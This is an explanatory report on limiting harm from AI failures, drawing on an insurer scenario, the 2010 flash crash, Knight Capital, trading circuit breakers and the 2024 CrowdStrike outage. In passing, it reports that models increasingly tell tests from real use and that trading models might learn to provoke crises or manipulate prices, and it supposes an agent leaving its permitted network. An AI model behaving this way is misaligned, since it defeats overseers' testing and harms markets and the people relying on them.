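# Resilience and Consequence Management for AI-Driven Failures

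## Why well-run AI systems still fail, and what limits the harm

Consequence management is everything people do to limit the harm from a failure once it has begun. For artificial intelligence (AI), this includes noticing that a system is failing, stopping it, telling the people affected, keeping essential services running, repairing the damage and learning from the event. The people who do this may work for the developer, which builds the AI model, for the deployer, which uses the model in a product or service, or for a regulator or hospital that had no say in how the model was built or used. Prevention comes earlier and consists of training a model well, testing it and restricting what it can access.

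The term "consequence management" comes from emergency planning. *Consequence Management*, a page by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, collects official definitions. One, from a 2001 American counter-terrorism plan, covers protecting public health, restoring government services and bringing relief to victims. The Canadian definition covers any emergency. A 1996 US Defense Department text on radiological accidents also includes advance planning and training. This wider definition makes sense for AI, because much of what shortens a response has to be in place before the failure.

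Resilience is broader than consequence management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The report gives examples for cyberattacks. Stronger login checks help a network resist an attack, dividing the network into sealed parts lets the rest keep working while one part is down, offline backups allow recovery, and incident reports help people change the system afterwards. Resistance overlaps with prevention, while the other three functions concern a shock that has already arrived. A hospital that can go back to paper records is resilient even if its software never fails, and staff who switch to paper when it does fail are doing consequence management.

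### Where the remaining failures come from

A well-run AI system here means one that was tested by its developer before release, is monitored by its deployer in use, and operates within the law. These measures do not reduce the failure rate to zero, and engineers plan for some failures even in ordinary software. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets a target of 99.9% success, which allows 1,000 errors for a service that receives a million requests in four weeks.

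The same arithmetic gives less comfortable results at larger scale. Suppose a health insurer uses one model to approve or refuse 5 million claims a day, and the model gets one claim in 10,000 wrong. The model is 99.99% accurate but still makes 500 wrong decisions a day, or about 180,000 a year. The same effect occurs in real services. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts that at around 500,000 people. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused their condition.

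Testing also has a statistical limit. If a tester runs n cases and sees no errors, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, the insurer would need to run about 30,000 test claims without an error. That test would still miss a fault that affects one claim in a million 97 times in 100, and the fault would then occur about five times a day in service.

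This assumes that the test claims resemble the real ones, and often they do not. Bengio and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail when the background lighting shifts, and note that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. They also report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, add that risk depends on who uses a model, at what scale and in what kind of society, which tests of the model alone do not measure. The system also changes after testing, and Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes.

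Some failures arise from how components work together rather than from any single one. AI agents are systems that use tools such as a browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and developers increasingly connect them so that one agent divides up a job and others do the parts. If a job has twenty steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time, and nobody checks the work between steps, the whole job fails about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as any one step. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread and grow through interactions between agents, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts directly on the world. They also say that evidence from deployed systems was limited as of February 2026.

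### One model and fifty thousand clerks

An insurer without AI would make mistakes too. If a clerk handles 100 claims a day, 5 million daily claims require 50,000 clerks. If each clerk errs once in 10,000 claims, they make 500 errors a day in total. That is the same average as with AI, but the errors follow a quite different pattern.

The clerks' mistakes are mostly independent. One clerk misreads a date, and another confuses two patients. Their daily total therefore stays within about 45 of 500 on nineteen days out of twenty, and almost never exceeds 600. The model's mistakes have a common source. Suppose an update makes it refuse every claim for one kind of treatment, which accounts for 2% of all claims. The insurer then wrongly refuses 100,000 claims on the first day, all for the same reason and all starting within the same minute. If that happened on one day in 200 and the model made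 no mistakes on the other 199, the average would still be 500 a day, so an auditor who looked only at the yearly average could not tell the two insurers apart.

Relying on one model also makes second opinions less useful. A patient who resubmits a claim to an office staffed by people will probably reach a different clerk, who may well get it right. A single model will repeat its error on the same claim, and if the insurer also uses that model to screen appeals, the appeal will fail as well. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that agents built on one base model, or using the same tools, may fail together. Engineers call this common-mode failure, and a backup that shares a cause of failure with the main system gives no protection against that cause.

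Clerks can make the same error too, since they share a manual and a bad instruction from head office can mislead all of them. But the instruction takes days to reach every desk, and a clerk is likely to query it along the way. A shared model's errors are easier to repair once someone has found the fault, because one correction fixes every later decision and staff can use good logs to find every claim that went wrong. Errors that are alike do more harm before discovery, however, so the total harm depends heavily on how long discovery takes.

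### Harm as a rate multiplied by time

A rough formula makes this precise:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + cost of stopping + cost of recovering

Reliability engineers use a similar formula. Google Cloud advises them to rank risks by time to detect, time to repair, time between failures and the impact on users. The formula above counts the time to decide separately because, with AI systems, deciding often takes the longest.

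The faulty update described earlier produces 100,000 wrong refusals a day, or about 4,200 an hour. Suppose complaints take two days to reach someone who understands them, the insurer's managers take a day to agree on a shutdown, and engineers take an hour to carry it out. The update then runs for 73 hours and produces about 304,000 wrong refusals. With an automatic monitor that spots the pattern in an hour, and no other changes, the total drops to 26 hours and about 108,000 refusals, nearly all from the day managers spend deciding. If an engineer on duty can also stop the system on her own authority, and takes ten minutes to decide, the total drops to 2 hours 10 minutes and about 9,000 refusals. Faster detection alone prevents nearly two thirds of the wrong refusals, but more than 100,000 remain as long as the decision takes a day, even if detection is immediate.

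A single clerk who misunderstood the same rule might wrongly refuse two claims a day. If her supervisor took the same 73 hours to correct her, about six patients would need reimbursing, which makes that response time adequate for a clerk's errors. To hold the model's errors to 500, an ordinary day's worth, the insurer would have to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the model within about seven minutes. No committee works that fast, which is the argument for a circuit breaker, a rule fixed in advance that automatically halts activity when a measured limit is crossed.

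Stopping the system also does harm, which the last two terms of the formula represent. If the insurer switches the model off for a day and has no reduced or manual way of working to fall back on, all 5 million claims wait. With 2% of decisions wrong, a shutdown is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does at least 50 times the harm of a day's delay. At the ordinary error rate of one in 10,000, it would have to do at least 10,000 times the harm, so the sensible course is to leave the system on and correct mistakes one by one. A decent fallback reduces the harm of stopping, which makes it easier to stop early.

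The formula also applies only when the rate is steady. When errors spread from system to system, the rate climbs and delay does far more harm. A fault that begins by causing 10 harmful events an hour and doubles every hour will have caused about 900 after six hours and about 59,000 after twelve. Some harm also continues after the system is stopped. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Each hour saved at that peak prevented about 6,700 images, but those already published continued to circulate.

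### The phases of a response

Limiting harm starts with detecting the failure, which often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Monitors miss some failures and also raise false alarms, which staff have to sort through. In the insurer's case, a doctor's office might well notice the problem before it shows up on any dashboard.

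After detecting a failure, the operator decides whether to stop the system, which need not mean shutting it down completely. The insurer could return to the previous version of the model or send only the affected claims to people. The operator also notifies the people affected, who may then be able to protect themselves. A patient, for example, can postpone a payment or call a helpline. Meanwhile, staff work to keep essential services running, which in a hospital or a power grid can matter more than the fault itself. In American emergency doctrine, as the Department of the Interior describes it, "response" covers this short-term work of saving lives, protecting property and meeting basic needs.

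Besides correcting the model, the insurer has to find the 9,000 or 304,000 patients, reverse the refusals and pay what it owes, and it may have to compensate people who went without treatment. A hasty repair can also destroy the evidence needed to learn from the failure. For example, an operator who wipes a machine to get it running again may lose the only record of why it failed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators need logs of how people used the system and what agents did, as well as records of changes, safeguards and approvals.

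Three durations, each measured from the start of a failure, describe how well an organization handled it. Detection time ends when someone notices the failure, notification time when those affected are told, and recovery time when normal service returns. Recovery can come before notification, as when a company restores its service and tells its customers weeks later.

### Hazard, near miss, incident, disaster

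Responders also need terms for how far an event has progressed. Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted the most widely used set for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or series of events in which these could plausibly lead to such harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

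In the insurer example, the faulty update is a hazard while it awaits release. If an engineer catches it an hour before launch, it is a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The OECD counts near misses as hazards. The update becomes an incident when the first patient is wrongly refused. If every insurer in the country ran the same model and hospitals began turning patients away, it could become a disaster. Whether it did would depend as much on the hospitals' reserves as on the model.

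Responders need a slightly wider definition of "incident" that includes events where an AI system broke a limit set for it without hurting anyone. An agent that leaves its permitted network needs to be stopped at once, whether or not it has caused damage. Reporting laws mostly define narrower categories.

### How ready anyone is

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against AI risks in particular, though research on disasters, climate and health offers encouraging but indirect evidence that such measures reduce vulnerability and speed recovery. Funding is also small. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting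 societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. A plausible reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each company or agency has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

A country's resilience is also hard to measure. Gandhi and colleagues propose assessing a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia, they found gaps worth closing, for example in medical stockpiles, but they had no baseline for judging whether the country's overall performance was good enough. Strength in one area may also help little if another is weak. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because airline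 staff could not get to work.

The governance of incidents has more basic gaps. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no near-miss surveillance system for AI is widely used, although mature high-risk industries treat one as a normal part of detection. They also ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether harm that one model spreads over many people counts as one incident or many. In the insurer's case, 304,000 refusals would be a major incident if counted together, but if they were handled as separate minor complaints, they might never reach anyone with the authority to act.

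Gomez and colleagues tested this kind of blind spot. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves international attention and applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but were harder to apply to harm that accumulates. The mass production of deepfakes qualified only after the team grouped the individual images into one cluster. Even then, it did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the team's judgement seems to have mattered more than the severity scale. Ten cases that the team chose and scored itself are thin evidence, but the difficulty with accumulating harm is real.

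Some harms have no clear start from which to measure detection time. Psychological harm from long conversations with chatbots, for example, continues at a low level across a large population, so a rule triggered by the presence of harm would fire constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead, much as banks expect some fraud losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would first have to count the same thing. At present, OpenAI reports "risk factors for psychosis, mania, and suicidal ideation", while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but their counts can't be added together.

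## The 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, so they have decades of experience with rules that halt activity automatically. Such a rule paused one market in time during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but none stopped a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Both events are relevant to AI because the programs acted faster than their supervisors could, as many AI systems do. The programs were not AI in today's sense, since they followed fixed instructions and did not learn.

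### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, reconstructed the day in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Share prices were already falling that afternoon on news of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. The main market affected was the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Standing orders to buy E-Minis fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

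At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary and press coverage, names the seller as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This sale took 20 minutes.

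The 9% rule created a feedback loop because the program sold faster when trading volume rose, even if no new buyers had arrived. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would then sell at a pace of 900 a minute. If high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, doubled the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program would sell 1,800 a minute. These firms probably bought the program's first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings, and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of related assets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

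Buyers then almost disappeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the futures exchange CME, said the price fell the last 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

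The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. The pause therefore helped even though the original cause, the selling program, continued, apparently because it gave buyers time to return. One event can't prove this, and CME Group, which told Congress that its pause had helped, was not a neutral judge. But its comparison of the two markets offers some support, since the futures stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no equivalent, kept falling.

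The worst disruption in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading but could cover only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number left the market. Each pause was reasonable for the firm involved, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Customers' orders to sell at any price then met placeholder quotes, which firms post at absurd prices only to meet their obligation to quote. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

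Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. That covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Trades closer to the 2:40 level stood, including sales at 55% below it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' preliminary findings to 18 May and the full ones to 30 September.

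### Knight Capital loses $10 million a minute

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a routine software update. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The update was to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the switch on, the eighth server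 ran the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions, which it still had to get rid of after the 45 minutes. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of corporate enforcement cases, records that Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

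Beginning at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic link could have stopped the router almost immediately.

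Knight spent most of the 45 minutes on the deciding and stopping stages of the earlier formula for harm over time. It had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They made matters worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Going back to the previous version is normally a quick way to undo a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault.

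The SEC already had a rule that required brokers to cap their exposure automatically, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live quotes. The firm corrected that mistake but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

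### The brakes in use today

The market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. JD Supra summarised the rules after the first halt of March 2020:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

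According to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about*, each level of trading halt can trigger only once a day, and none applies outside regular trading hours. In May 2010 the market fell over 4% and then another 5 to 6%, which would have crossed today's 7% threshold.

Individual shares have their own trading halts, first introduced within weeks of the flash crash. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes a trial rule that halted an S&P 500 share for five minutes if it moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 shares in the index had fallen that fast on 6 May. The rule's weakness was that it halted trading only after a bad trade had happened.

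Price bands, which replaced the single-stock circuit breakers, prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. For larger, more actively traded shares priced above $3, the band extends 5% above and below a reference price, the average over the previous five minutes. According to Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs*, the limits are 10% for other shares above $3, 20% for shares from $0.75 to $3, and the lesser of 15 cents or 75% for shares below $0.75. If the reference price is $25, a large company's share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25, so it could not sell for one cent. When the lowest asking price falls to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw those offers. If the offers remain, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and, according to the LULD Plan, may extend the pause by five more.

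A 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires each trading firm to have its own "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. This would have done little for Knight, whose orders were executed as fast as the router sent them. The regulation's limit on how many times a strategy can repeat itself fits Knight's case better. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts from real-time monitoring must also appear within five seconds.

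### How the halts performed

The price bands trigger pauses frequently, as an SEC staff paper documents. Their hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when a sell-off that began in China reached New York. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this safely when some of the shares have stopped trading. Many funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Pausing one security protected investors from extreme prices in it but made others harder to price. The S&P 500 fell less than 7%, too little to trigger the market-wide halt.

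The market-wide circuit breaker was triggered four times in March 2020. On 9 March, as Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* reported, the S&P 500 fell 7% within minutes of the opening and set off the first market-wide halt since 1997. Others followed on 12, 16 and 18 March. Trading stopped and restarted as planned each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. But it closed about 12% down on 16 March, and prices continued to fall until later that month. Many people still wanted to sell after the 15-minute halts because the pandemic had made companies worth less. A pause can correct a price that no longer reflects anyone's judgement, as in 2010, but it helps much less when investors have changed their minds about what companies are worth.

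### Can a halt cause the fall it is meant to stop?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a visible threshold pulls the price towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, because they may be unable to sell later. If enough investors do this, the halt comes sooner. A halt in one market can also push selling into another that remains open.

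The clearest case for the objection is China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the market fell 5%, halted, and reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening, so the trading day lasted under half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that night. A milder case occurred in New York in October 1997, when the market reopened after a half-hour halt and the Dow Jones index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market early.

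However, an industry working group that reviewed the four halts of March 2020 concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended and had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the industry that runs the halts, so its conclusion calls for some caution. No one can observe how the same day would have gone without a halt, and panic would explain a rapid fall towards a threshold just as well as a magnet effect.

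The design probably accounts for some of the difference. When trading resumed after the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so it made sense for investors to sell at once. In the US in 2020, the next threshold was six points away and would trigger only another 15-minute halt. Other circuit breakers should therefore leave a wide gap between the threshold for a short pause and the one for a full shutdown.

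Short pauses are less likely to cause a rush, but they may not last long enough. The regulators' advisory committee judged that the five-second futures pause had worked well in 2010 but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, doubted that five seconds would be enough after a major news event.

### Trading systems that think alike

The 2010 pause succeeded because it gave other traders time to look at the falling price and disagree with it. Regulators now worry that fewer traders will disagree if many firms use similar AI models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of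 the major economies, had listed firms behaving alike and depending on a few AI suppliers among its concerns in 2024. In October 2025 it added that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has suggested that exchanges consider whether their circuit breakers suit AI-driven trading, but its evidence that the problem has already appeared is weak. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) cites a speech by the IMF's Tobias Adrian about the sudden fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024. The abstract treats the fall as linked to algorithmic trading, while the body reports only that Adrian thought AI-driven strategies may have influenced it. The paper also cites research in which a learning algorithm could manipulate prices with orders not meant to be carried out, though the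 research does not show that this has caused a crash in a real market.

A circuit breaker responds to the price, so it can halt trading even when nobody knows why the models are selling. But if most potential buyers rely on one model, they may reach the same conclusion after a 15-minute halt as before it, unless people use the time to overrule the model.

### A global register of AI incidents in finance

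Regulators would need to compare incidents across firms and countries to know how often AI systems fail together. Gupta and colleagues searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. None appeared in four public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports and volunteers. Financial firms report such errors to their regulators in confidence, and regulators rarely publish them.

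One proposed solution is a semi-public global database to which only regulators would contribute. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5% or pushed volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. Each entry would have 15 fields, including the type of AI system, its share of trading, whether a person was supervising it and whether a safety mechanism was triggered. Entries would give volumes and prices as percentages and omit dates and times, so that outsiders could not identify the firm.

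The field for safety mechanisms would be valuable because it would build up a record of when those mechanisms work. The volume threshold looks too low, since many shares trade 20% above their monthly average on an ordinary busy day. Leaving out the time is a bigger problem, because nobody could calculate detection or recovery time, or see that systems in Tokyo and New York failed in the same minute. Simultaneous failures like these are the most important pattern for a register of shared failures to show. Regulators could keep exact times in a confidential version and publish the rest.

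We can learn little about the database's value from its test. Because they had only 20 real cases, Gupta and colleagues generated 2,999 artificial ones modelled on them. They report 92% precision in detecting patterns that signal market risk, but their statistical model explained only 3% of the variation. Any pattern in the artificial records may also come from the software that produced them.

### Why other industries can't simply copy the halts

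A share price is a single number, published continuously and accepted by everyone in the market, so there is little dispute about when it crosses a 7% threshold. Few other AI failures have such a clear measure. The health insurer described earlier could count refusals by the minute, but would learn which were wrong only after someone reviewed them. It could set a circuit breaker to trip on a sudden rise in refusals, but would have to accept some false alarms.

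An exchange can also pause everyone trading on it at once, and all E-Mini trading went through one exchange. American shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 the separate pauses of individual firms made the shortage of buyers worse, which is why the price bands now apply across all exchanges. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control and can withdraw it, as happened to two Claude models in June 2026. Once people have downloaded a model and run copies on their own computers, nobody can halt all the copies.

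Trading can stop briefly with little harm, and this condition is the hardest to reproduce in other fields. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes still owns the same shares afterwards, and the exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash that evening. But a patient may need a scan read within those 15 minutes, and nobody can undo a wrong dose of medicine after the patient has taken it. A hospital can safely use an automatic halt only if its staff can take over the work as soon as the system stops.

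## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the limits of backups

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. The cause was an ordinary software fault in the part of CrowdStrike's product that compares a computer's activity with fixed patterns, which is separate from the product's AI models. The case is useful for AI because developers distribute AI services in much the same way. One supplier makes a change centrally, and within minutes it reaches thousands of organisations, often including their backup systems.

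### A 78-minute mistake

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of attack. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so that it can catch malware that loads before other programs. When kernel software fails, Windows stops the whole machine, whereas an ordinary program that fails just closes.

Falcon receives two kinds of update. New versions of the software go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files of detection patterns skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes such files as configuration data, not code. The faulty update was one of these files and went to every online Windows machine with a Falcon version released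 since late February, so customers who had stayed a version behind could still receive it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the patterns, which had 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. One of the two patterns sent on 19 July had a specific entry there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed the machine.

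CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but its 12 automated test cases also used the wildcard. The program that checked each new file before release assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, and the company gave this as one reason for releasing the new one without first trying it on a live machine.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, a quick response for a fault of this size. Machines that came online later were unharmed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that fewer than 1% of all Windows machines had crashed, but many of them ran critical services.

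Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. Each time one restarted, it loaded the bad file from disk and crashed again, often before it could download the corrected version. Some machines downloaded it after a few restarts. On the others, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

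### Flights, patients, emergency calls and payments

Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights on the first day, 4.6% of the schedule. Koenig (2024) reported in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* that the crash disabled check-in systems and the programs that calculate an aircraft's weight and balance. Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights.

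The best figures for hospitals come from a team that was already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware attacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) found that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%) lost at least one service immediately after the update. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly related to patient care, such as systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading health records. Most of the others were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the outages timed with the team's main method, about 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

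These scans detect that a system has stopped responding. They can't show that CrowdStrike's update caused the failure or that any patient came to harm, and an unrelated fault had hit Microsoft's cloud service the evening before. Still, the timing is hard to explain without the update. On one type of connection, the team counted an average of six failures a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 on the day itself.

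Computer Weekly reported that a records system used by more than half of family doctors' practices in Britain went down. The outage also disrupted 911 lines in the US, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Alaska's state troopers warned that many call centres were not working correctly and gave out other phone numbers. The number of failed calls is hard to establish because people who got no answer may have called again or driven to a hospital.

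Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, about $1.15 billion of it at banks. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the total. In India, the central bank found that the outage affected only ten banks and finance companies. Few banks there used CrowdStrike, and many kept their critical systems off the cloud.

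### Why one airline needed days

The three largest US airlines all stopped flights on the Friday morning of the outage, but they recovered at different speeds. The airline figures below come from Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*, and the hospital group's come from *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025).

| Organisation | Time to recover | Scale of disruption |
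|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | Largely by the same evening | 51 cancellations by the main airline the next day |
| United Airlines | Three days | Over 1,400 flights cancelled |
| Delta Air Lines | Over five days | About 7,000 flights cancelled, 1.3 million customers affected |
| ECU Health, nine hospitals in North Carolina | Most devices within a day | 8,647 crashes on about 14,500 devices |

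Delta had more to repair. It said that 60% of its most important applications, including the backups, ran on Windows, and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, the resets would take 10,000 hours of work, or 50 hours for 200 technicians working without a break. The actual times are not public, but at that rate repairs could take days even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes.

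The crew-scheduling program caused a longer delay. Delta got it running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, but it couldn't keep up with the changes. Every cancelled flight left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, which created more changes to process. If such a program can handle 1,000 changes an hour and 1,200 arrive, it falls 200 further behind every hour, even without any fault. Crews who had reached the gate used up their legal working hours waiting for colleagues, so Delta had to cancel those flights too. On the Monday it cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200, according to Fortune (2024).

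American's chief executive, Robert Isom, said that an airline has to keep track of its crews and act before it loses the ability to recover, but the company declined to go into detail. A lawyer for Microsoft (2024) argued that Delta had apparently failed to modernise its systems and that its crew program ran on other companies' technology. Delta replied that the outage had flooded the program with incomplete data. Both sides were preparing for a possible lawsuit, and both explanations may be true. Luck may also have mattered, since airlines with experienced staff on shift that night had an advantage.

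ECU Health's recovery is better documented, though its own staff wrote the account. Most of its crashed machines recovered after a restart, and only 729 needed repair by hand. Many of its servers load a clean copy of their software every time they start, so restarting removed the bad file. The update also arrived just after midnight local time, when many of the servers that run the patient records system were idle, and the system stayed up.

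ECU was slow to escalate the outage. Its first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m., three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, but the executive on call did not hear of them until 3:40 and the command centre did not open until 5:30. After that the response was simple and effective. Informatics specialists who already knew the clinical staff phoned every ward, went to the hospitals and used sticky notes to mark machines that someone had already reported.

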